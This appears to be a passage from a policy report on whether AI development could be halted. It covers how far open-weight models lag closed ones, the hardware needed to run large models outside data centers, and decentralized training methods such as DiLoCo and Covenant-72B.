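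Epoch AI thinks even this lag may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers also keep some of their strongest closed models to themselves, and the measured lag leaves out any model that outsiders haven't tested.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for earlier open models to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2. But Epoch AI's average for general capabilities rose from three months, for the period up to October 2025, to four. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 led the evaluator Arena's ranking for designing web pages, ahead of Fable 5, but the government testers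 found it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. Most of this evidence fits a lag of around half a year, and somewhat more on hard private tests.

The lag is roughly how long a government or a hospital has to prepare. When a closed model first becomes able to find and exploit software flaws, its developer can check customers, block dangerous requests and cut people off. These controls no longer work once an open model has the same ability. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that defenders have less time to get ready for new kinds of attack.

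The average lag can mislead after a sudden jump, however. AISI considers Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest advances in hacking it has seen. With a lag of six to seven months, an open equivalent would have appeared in October or November. In mid-October the best open model matched the closed models of mid-March to mid-April, about the level just before that jump, so catching up could take longer than usual. The lag can also vary by field. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, expects them to stay closest in coding, where public data is plentiful and computers can check the answers.

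### Marin and the hardware an open model needs

Developers don't need a gigawatt site to produce a large open model. The clearest public example is Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and publishes its code, training data and experiments as it works. In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active per token. A foundation set up by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife donated the compute, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) by Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's full-time engineers.

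The plan was to use 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks for about three months, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). Those racks hold 792 chips at about 2.5 H100e each, for a total of roughly 2,000 H100e, or about 1/750 of Colossus 2. Together they would draw a little over a megawatt, far too little for the building to stand out in a satellite image. The planned training compute was 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a quarter of the estimate for V4-Pro and nearly three times the upper training limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

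Marin's engineers first trained four much smaller models, at about 1% of the final run's cost, to work out how error should fall as the model grows and to catch problems early. One test showed that training could become unstable and break down partway through, so they changed the method. They also published a prediction of the large model's score on a standard test of text prediction.

Open Athena expected pre-training to finish on December 1, with further training to follow, but had apparently not announced a final score by December 5. Marin therefore shows that a nonprofit with donated chips can attempt a run of this size, though the quality of the resulting model is not yet proven. Huxiu warns that parameter count and FLOP total alone would not make it a frontier model, because much depends on the data and later refinement.

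Marin's openness about its methods could matter more than its weights. Open weights let people use a model, but Marin also shows them how it was built, including which attempts failed. RAND's researchers want closed developers to guard this kind of knowledge. Few groups could repeat the whole training run, but a university or company could use the methods for a smaller one.

### The arguments over release

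Open weights let a bank or a hospital run a model on its own machines, without sending private data to another company, and adapt it to its own work. A poorer country can use a strong model without paying to train one. Users are also better protected against a sudden cutoff. The June order that cut off Fable's customers could not have cut off people running V4 on their own machines.

Releasing a model's weights also lets outside researchers study its internals, test it without the developer's consent, and publish what they find. They still can't see most of its training data unless the developer publishes that too, as Marin does.

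Supporters also argue that releasing weights spreads power. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, contrasts open release with a closed approach that lets a few companies and nations monopolize AI's benefits. Xinhua is praising Chinese companies, but many people outside China share the concern. Open weights reduce the power of model developers more than that of chip owners, though, because serving a model to millions of people still takes a large data center.

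The strongest objection to releasing weights is that a developer can't take them back if the release turns out to be a mistake. If there is real doubt about what a model could help people do, the developer can keep the weights closed this year and still publish them next year.

Safeguards are the other weakness. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards already allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Epoch AI had GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

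Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Leaving out knowledge should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, but a skilled group could try to teach the model what was missing.

The two sides disagree most about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the risk research group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different defenders, since a software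 company may patch a flaw the same day, while a hospital with old equipment may never patch it.

Many of the most outspoken people in the debate over open weights have a commercial interest in it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could be "a dystopian hellscape". Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that American developers would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw them as serious competition.

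One developer's decision to withhold its weights may also achieve little while others keep publishing theirs. If DeepSeek had not released V4 in April, people could still have downloaded GLM-5.2 by the end of June. This weakens the case against any single release but strengthens the case for rules that apply to all developers, which barely exist. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of some closed models' hacking abilities but reportedly doesn't cover open models.

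### What could end the flow

Developers could stop publishing their weights. Meta used to release the weights of its leading models, but Epoch AI's data list its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's service. Alibaba has also kept some of its stronger Qwen models closed, though in July it promised to publish the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. Training gets more expensive as models grow, and a developer that publishes its weights has to compete with every other company that can host them.

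A shortage of chips can give a developer a reason to release its weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after introducing Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the weights made practical sense, since other companies could then run K3 on their own chips for users Moonshot could not serve itself.

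The same shortage makes the next model harder to train, and Moonshot's releases would probably slow further if it lost access to American chips abroad. Huawei's chips could replace some of them but would take longer to train a model. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s might take five days. He thinks 50,000 to 100,000 of the Huawei chips could support the whole project if they were available for much of a year. That is only 3 to 7% of Huawei's expected output for 2026, but DeepSeek and others need those chips too. Shortages would therefore probably widen the lag without ending the releases.

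On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so V4 would be exempt. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. A new model would not yet be public, so its first release would presumably require a license through the simplified process.

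Brand and Lambert think people overreacted to the draft, since it would approve open-source technology automatically. Another possible motive they mention is to stop Western companies from buying Chinese AI startups, as nearly happened with Manus. But they also report a worry that Beijing could later use the framework to restrict its AI industry. A government that already has a licensing system can replace automatic approval with a real review much faster than it could create a review process from nothing.

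Even a complete halt in China would not end open releases. The American startup Reflection released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, in October, and Nvidia still releases its Nemotron models. Brand and Lambert consider Beam the strongest American open model under a permissive license, though not the smartest open model overall. If the Chinese releases stopped, the lag would probably grow for some time, but people would keep using and modifying the models they had already downloaded.

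## Running a large model outside a large data center

Anyone can download DeepSeek V4-Pro, but few people own a machine that can run it. This need for hardware limits how far a copied model can spread, whether its developer published the weights or someone stole them. Running a model for one person takes far less hardware than running it for a million.

### Memory, speed and distance

A chip can use a model's weights quickly only if they are in its fast memory, and V4-Pro's weights take up about 865 gigabytes. Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, says the model needs at least a server with eight of Nvidia's H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total, while eight H100s have only 640. A machine with too little memory can keep fetching weights from its storage drive, but this is extremely slow. Wccftech mentions a demonstration in which an iPhone 17 Pro ran a 400-billion-parameter model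 at 0.6 tokens per second.

Memory also limits speed. To produce a token, the machine has to read every weight that the token uses, and when it serves one user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Willison describes this stage as limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. For one user, then,

highest speed in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read per token

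Apple's 2025 Mac Studio, a desktop computer, can read 819 gigabytes per second from memory. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If the computer had to read all of them for every token, it could produce at most 2.4 tokens per second. But the model is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion parameters per token, or 18.5 gigabytes, which raises the maximum to 44 tokens per second. In a test that AppleInsider reported, one Mac Studio produced 21.1 tokens per second.

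The Mac still needed enough memory to hold all 336 gigabytes. Mixture-of-experts designs have made large models fast enough to run on a desktop, but they haven't reduced the amount of memory the models need.

When no single machine has enough memory, several can each hold some of the model's layers. The first machine runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on down the chain. The result is small enough for a home internet connection. But the next token depends on the current one, which has to pass through every machine first:

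time per token = total computing time on all machines + total time spent sending results between them

Splitting the layers between two desktops therefore doubles the memory without speeding up the output for one user, as the programmer antirez points out. Machines can instead share the work inside each layer. This can speed up the output, but the machines have to exchange data many times per token, so even a short delay adds up. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports 5 tokens per second for Moonshot's Kimi K2 on Macs with a standard connection and 25 with a new kind of link that cuts the delay by 99%. Such links are cables between machines in the same room, and the internet has nothing comparable.

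### Petals and its successors

Petals is a volunteer network that began in 2022 as part of BigScience, an open research project. Each volunteer's computer holds some of a model's layers, and a user's request passes through a chain of computers that together hold the whole model. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2023) ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, this way on gaming GPUs at about one token per second.

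BigScience's *Petals* website later listed speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and up to 4 for Falcon (180 billion). That is roughly as fast as people read, and BigScience considered it enough for chatbots. It is much less suitable for today's reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. At 4 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 21 minutes.

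The newest large model on the Petals website is Llama 3.1, from July 2024, so the public network seems to have fallen behind. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further, using seven gaming chips in separate data centers, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between machines. Its software spreads each copy of the model over as few machines as possible, since an extra hop usually adds more time than the extra chip saves. It then picks a route for each request, combining layers from different copies if some machines are busy. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the seven chips handled about 0.4 requests per second, or 35,000 a day.

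In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model over the internet, dividing it between gaming chips in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania and processing 32 requests together. Sending data between machines took 57% of the time, compared with 18% when the chips were in one data center.

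Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, compresses the data and splits the requests into smaller groups, so that a chip can work on one group while another is in transit. On three chips in California, New Jersey and Canada, it produced 108 tokens per second, compared with 89 for Petals. It handled 32 requests at once, so each received about 3.4 tokens per second. BloomBee is designed for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents.

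The largest of their LLaMA models had 65 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion. Holding V4-Pro would take about 30 gaming chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each. At 10 milliseconds per hop, every token would spend 0.3 seconds in transit, so a user would get at most about three tokens per second. Volunteers also switch their computers off. If each of the 30 computers were online 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). Spare copies of each layer would help, but they require more volunteers.

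People who join such networks may care more about independence than speed. *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* (Belshaw and Watson, 2026) describes a plan for an online session in which participants would run one model across their own computers. Belshaw and Watson wanted to see what it was like to depend less on a few huge companies, and acknowledged that a group of laptops cannot match a hyperscale data center.

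### One server, linked desktops and the internet

The table compares published tests of the three settings. Only the server ran a current large model.

| Setting | Model (parameters) | Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Cost per million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight Nvidia B200s | DeepSeek V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 32 | about 30 | about $4 |
| Four linked Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | 1 | 28 | about $11 |
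| Three chips linked over the internet | LLaMA (30 billion) | 32 | 3.4 | about $4 |

The server's speed figure comes from Lambda, another company that rents out chips. Its cost assumes $1.73 per chip per hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate in *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* for a hyperscaler that owns its chips. Geerling (2025) tested the Macs in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* and put their price at just under $40,000. The table spreads that price over four years of nonstop use and leaves out electricity. The internet figure uses Chen and colleagues' rental price of $0.56 per chip per hour, and looks cheap mainly because the model is so small.

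A small group can rent a server instead of buying one. In early November, Spheron was renting out eight H200s for $38.40 an hour, or $1.20 an hour per person for 32 people if the server could handle them all at once. Eight H200s count as 8 H100e, half the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 16, so a group could also run V4-Pro on its own server without exceeding the limit.

Desktops could probably run V4-Pro at a usable speed too. According to antirez, two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each could hold the full model. In August, Apple (2026) introduced a Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. V4-Pro reads roughly 27 gigabytes of weights per token, so it could generate at most about 44 tokens per second at that bandwidth. If the new Macs reached about half their maximum speed, as the older one did with DeepSeek V3.1, one user would get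 a little over 20 tokens per second.

Adding more desktops increases speed, but not in proportion. DeepSeek V3.1 ran at 21.1 tokens per second on one Mac, 27.8 on two and 32.5 on four, according to AppleInsider, so four times the hardware gave about one and a half times the speed.

### A few users or a million

Data centers generate many more tokens per chip by serving many users at once. After a chip reads a weight from memory, it can apply that weight to several users' tokens in little extra time. In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens go to different experts, so the operator needs a great many requests to keep every expert busy. A desktop with one user has to read billions of weights for each token it generates.

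Each user's speed falls as more people share the chips. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. An operator with plenty of customers can choose a speed in between that keeps the cost per token low. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports a cost of $0.30 per million tokens, counting both input and output, at 50 tokens per second per user. By the same measure, Lambda's server costs about $0.84, though the two tests used different mixes of input and output, and SemiAnalysis included setups with several servers working together.

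AI agents demand more of hardware than people chatting do. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware test that replays real coding sessions of up to 200 turns. The average request contains about 27,000 tokens because it includes the agent's earlier work and the output of its tools. The system must keep each session's data in memory, so it can handle fewer sessions at once. Full racks handled more agents per chip and per megawatt than single servers did.

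Desktops are especially slow at handling long requests, because processing the input takes a lot of arithmetic. Each input token needs about two operations per active weight, so 27,000 tokens would take DeepSeek V3.1 about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Willison gives the 2025 Mac Studio's speed as 26 trillion operations per second, so processing those tokens would take it at least 77 seconds. An agent can reuse most of that work from one turn to the next, and the 2026 Macs are faster, but a desktop would still struggle with more than a few agents.

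As a rough extrapolation from Lambda's test, ten thousand agents at 30 tokens per second each would need 313 such servers, or about 2,500 B200s. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, these would draw around 5 megawatts. Coding agents would need more, since Lambda's requests had only about 8,000 tokens of input. Running that many agents would take a data center, but it could be a fairly small one, well below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which satellite monitoring works best.

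Serving a million simultaneous users of V4-Pro would take 31,250 of these servers, with 250,000 chips. That is about 625,000 H100e, or more than two fifths of Colossus 2. Better tuning could reduce the number of chips, but it would still be far more than anyone could spread across homes and offices. Giving each user four Macs would cost about $40 billion, close to what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

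The world's capacity for running agents is growing quickly, mostly in data centers. Epoch AI found in November that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by arithmetic speed had grown 2.6-fold. H100e ratings must therefore understate how well newer chips suit this work. Even so, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

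Closing the largest data centers would therefore end most AI services in their current form, but it would do little to stop a research group, a company or a criminal gang from running a downloaded model for its own use.

### How soon frontier performance reaches consumer hardware

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. The estimate was still Epoch AI's newest for consumer hardware in late November 2026, but it predates the jump in models' hacking ability in April 2026.

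A single, more expensive desktop could run a model about ten months behind the closed frontier once Apple releases the 512-gigabyte version of its new Mac Studio. Cult of Mac reported that Apple promised it for late October. The model, GLM-5.2, takes up 418 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026) notes that it fits with enough memory left to run, while the larger Kimi K3 does not fit. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, although compressing the weights to 4 bits may have reduced its quality.

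The models that smaller machines can run are also improving. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that OpenAI's open mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-120B, produces 40 to 60 tokens per second on a high-end Apple laptop, because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. It scored 33 on Artificial Analysis's general index. In April 2026, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 46 and takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Better training made it more capable in far less memory, which a mixture-of-experts design can't do by itself because all the parameters must still be stored.

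Buying the hardware may be harder than downloading the model. According to Wccftech, Apple's online store had no Mac Studios with 256 gigabytes of memory available before the new Macs came out. AI data centers probably contributed to the shortage by using so much of memory makers' capacity. While that continues, desktops that can hold a large model will likely remain scarce and expensive.

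## Training one model across distant sites

A desktop can run a large model, but training one takes hundreds or thousands of chips, and developers nearly always keep the chips close together. If developers could spread the work over distant sites, governments might find frontier training harder to locate and halt. Large companies want to link their own data centers for this purpose. A few small companies want strangers to pool their chips over the internet, so that people without a large data center could make new models.

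### Why chips usually train side by side

Training a large model takes far more memory than one chip has, so the developer has to divide the work among many chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main ways to do this. A developer can split the calculations inside each layer over several chips, give different layers to different chips, or give each group of chips a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training text. Meta combined all three to train Llama-405B on 16,384 H100s.

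However the developer divides the work, the chips have to keep exchanging results. They can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second inside one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers in the same data center. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is thousands of times slower than the link between two servers.

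Training with separate copies of the model seems the easiest to spread out. Each group of chips reads its share of the text and works out how it would adjust the weights. The groups then average their adjustments, and every copy changes in the same way before the next step begins. But even this is hopeless over a home connection. DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps to train, and Epoch AI calculates that each exchange of adjustments would take about eight days at 60 megabits per second:

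235,000 steps × 8 days per step ≈ 5,000 years

A single slow or broken chip also holds up all the others, because no group of chips can start the next step until every group has finished the last one. Meta's Llama run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The owner of a data center can swap in a spare machine and restart from the last save, but this works badly when the machines belong to volunteers who may switch them off at any moment.

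### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023. Its main idea is to have the sites communicate much less often.

Every site starts with the same weights. Each one then trains its own copy on its own text for many steps, without contacting the others, and works out how far its weights have moved. The sites share these changes, average them, and apply the result to the weights they all started from:

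new shared weights = old shared weights + step size × average change across the sites

The sites then begin another round from the new weights. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, notes that adding momentum gives a much better model than simple averaging.

DiLoCo found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the data they send by a factor of 500. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, communication time would fall from 5,000 years to 10. That is still far too long, but a connection faster than a home one would easily fix it. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends a slice of the weights at a time while training continues, so the sites need less bandwidth at once and spend less time waiting.

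Quality falls as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight costs about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then

extra compute needed ≈ 1.5 raised to the power log₈(number of sites)

For 10,000 sites this gives a factor of about six, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and it rests on a result for only eight sites.

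Plain DiLoCo also requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model and everything else that training keeps in memory, which for Llama-405B would fill about 160 H100s. A developer could therefore use it to split a large run among several small data centers, but not among thousands of home computers.

### Google's run over four regions

In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The connections between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Google could get from existing internet links without building a special network. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization.

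Older versions of DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest one at each exchange. In the new version, each site sends its changes to a central program, which combines them once enough have arrived and gives more weight to those from sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down misses a few rounds and catches up later, while the others keep training. Google can therefore mix chips of different generations and speeds in one run, and use chips that would otherwise sit idle.

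Only some of Google's headline results come from real training.

| Measure | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real experiments with Gemma 4 models |
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centers | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second | Simulated |
| Share of chip time doing useful work when hardware often fails | 27% | 88% | Simulated |

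The benchmark scores are close enough that few users would notice a difference. The comparison of useful work somewhat overstates Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage. It assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds, and that conventional training can't continue with fewer chips. Google already has a method that lets it continue, which achieves 58% useful work in the same simulation. With 150,000 chips, that method achieves 88%, and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups achieves 98%.

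The physical experiments used thousands of chips, not millions, and their 12-billion-parameter model is less than a hundredth of the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Google has shown that the method works over long distances, but a frontier run could still hit problems that didn't appear at this scale.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates what a far larger run would need. Its example spreads 10 gigawatts of capacity, about eight times as much as Colossus 2 has, over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber would link the sites. Together they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4.

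In this design, the sites would average their adjustments after every step, as groups of chips do inside one data center, instead of using DiLoCo. Each step in a run of this size would process about 1.1 billion tokens and take nearly five seconds. A signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and with enough bandwidth the whole exchange would take less than a quarter of a second, so it would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most.

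Connecting the data centers would take 6 petabits per second of bandwidth, 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would still cost only $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

A company might choose this design because it can't get 10 gigawatts in one place. Utilities hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt, and a request to connect 200 megawatts or more can take over 55 months. Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find the power. A network of sites needs more permits, has more parts that can break, and is harder to engineer. A campus also makes it easier to adopt new training methods, since the next important one might need much more communication.

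Companies have taken smaller steps in this direction. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft says it wants to link its large sites in different regions to train models across them.

Permits and satellite images would still reveal the sites. The average one in Epoch AI's example would have more than 400 megawatts, enough to rank among the largest in the world today. All the sites would also work for one company, so a government with authority over that company could stop the whole run with one order. Sabotage would become less effective, because losing one site would remove only about 4% of the compute, and a system like Google's could continue without it. Spreading out training under a single owner therefore weakens the threat of sabotage behind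 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction much more than it weakens a government's legal control.

### Training among strangers

Two projects in 2026 trained a model on chips that belonged to many people. When ownership is spread this way, it is harder to say whom a government would order to stop.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed no approval and could come and go freely. But the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100e in total, so a gaming PC would not have been enough.

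Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, as in DiLoCo, and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. It added the unsent changes to the next round's, so small changes that repeatedly went in the same direction eventually became large enough to send. This compression shrank each upload 146-fold, from about 288 gigabytes to 2. Since participants also uploaded only once every 30 steps, they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if they had shared everything at every step.

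Strangers who contribute to a training run may cheat, especially if they are paid. Contributors to Covenant-72B earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor, so someone could have tried to collect a reward for useless or copied work. A validator checked whether samples of the updates made the model better at predicting text. If an update helped more with random text than with the text the participant was supposed to have trained on, the participant lost points. The system also scaled the updates so that one abnormally large contribution couldn't dominate the average.

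The resulting model is decent by the standards of 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% after training on almost twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, including one of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the two models were trained on different data. But the method has improved. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would produce.

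The company Pluralis Research accepted much weaker machines for training Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model it described in July 2026. Contributors trained it over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics chips connected over the internet. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Pluralis divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so no machine had to hold the whole model. The stages would normally exchange too much data for a home connection, so Pluralis compressed the data about a hundredfold.

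Avraham and colleagues found that, relative to its chips' rated speed, the network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. That is impressive for machines that kept dropping out, but the network was very small. By the same figures, about 26 H100s in one building could have trained the model just as fast, and they would fit in four ordinary servers.

Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, published the model's finished weights for anyone to use. Pluralis instead wants models whose complete weights nobody ever holds, so that contributors could earn money from a model that none of them can copy. Such a model would be harder to steal than Claude, and in theory no single company could withdraw it. But Pluralis had a good deal of control over its first run, since its software admitted each machine and its servers saved the model's progress.

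Scattered machines are better suited to reinforcement learning, the part of later refinement in which a developer runs the model many times and rewards its better answers. Machines can generate the answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to wait for each other. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to refine an open 32-billion-parameter model into INTELLECT-2. It then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a centralized cluster, which suggests that even companies committed to decentralized training may use such a cluster when they have one.

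### How far internet training is behind

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B use all their parameters on every token, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough estimate of each run's compute. The table compares these runs with two of the conventional ones.

| Model | Chips connected by | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | The internet | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
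| Covenant-72B | The internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Data center networks | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 50 |
| Grok 4 | Data center networks | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

In December 2025 Epoch AI also put the largest internet runs about 1,000 times behind the frontier. It found that they had been growing much faster, by about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued,

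years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap would take about five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, and concluded that training over the internet was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

For organizers of training runs across distant sites, finding enough chips is a bigger problem than bandwidth. Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers and found enough untried combinations of methods for compressing the data sent between sites that much larger runs seemed feasible. Folding@home, which simulates proteins and is the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. If using so many machines reduced quality as much as a sixfold cut in compute, the result would match a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one place, only a little more than Marin planned to do with 11 racks.

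Paying chip owners might attract more chips than relying on volunteers. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt AI site, and the owners bought that equipment because they expected to be paid. An AI network of that size could complete a frontier training run. But its organizers would have to offer chip owners more than AI companies do, and those companies are short of chips and have customers waiting. The organizers would also get less training out of each chip.

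The 2026 runs seem to be below Epoch AI's trend. The largest internet runs it counted in December 2025 used at most about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another year of 20-fold growth would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by now. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March as the largest to date, used less than a twentieth of that compute, and Pluralis-8B was much smaller. Two runs are limited evidence, and somebody may be working on a bigger one.

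Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks decentralized training deserves attention even if these networks never catch up. In issue 439 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he calls it "a political technology". He counts about five companies, all American, that can afford a competitive training run, and thinks universities, governments and independent groups could pool their compute to train competitive models too. People who don't want a few companies to control AI would welcome this, but regulators would have many more developers to watch.

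### Claude's training compute

The frontier may also be closer than outsiders thought. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the progress of Claude's training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports him as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". The figures include later refinement of the models.

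Anthropic told a writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note from the writer that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025. The company also said that future models would be much bigger.

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP used about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, while Grok 4 used 1,000 times as much. In the formula above, the smaller ratio brings the date of catching up forward by only about a year. Because the statement is qualified by "most", it is also consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. If so, the gap to the very best models has narrowed less.

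Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic keeps its best methods secret, so the gap in compute is a poor guide to the gap in ability. Even if an internet project gathered 10²⁶ FLOP, it would not know how to make Claude with it. Covenant-72B achieved broadly similar results to Llama 2 70B, a model almost three years older, with a little over half the compute. Anthropic has evidently improved its methods by much more than that.

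DeepSeek's published methods may be a more realistic starting point. Its V4-Pro model took about 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the US government's testers put V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models. A network that trains over the internet might produce a similar model if it grew somewhat more than 20-fold, to make up for lost quality, and if its engineers could make DeepSeek's methods work over slow connections. But anyone can already download V4-Pro, so such a network would matter only if companies stopped publishing their weights or if it could train a better model.

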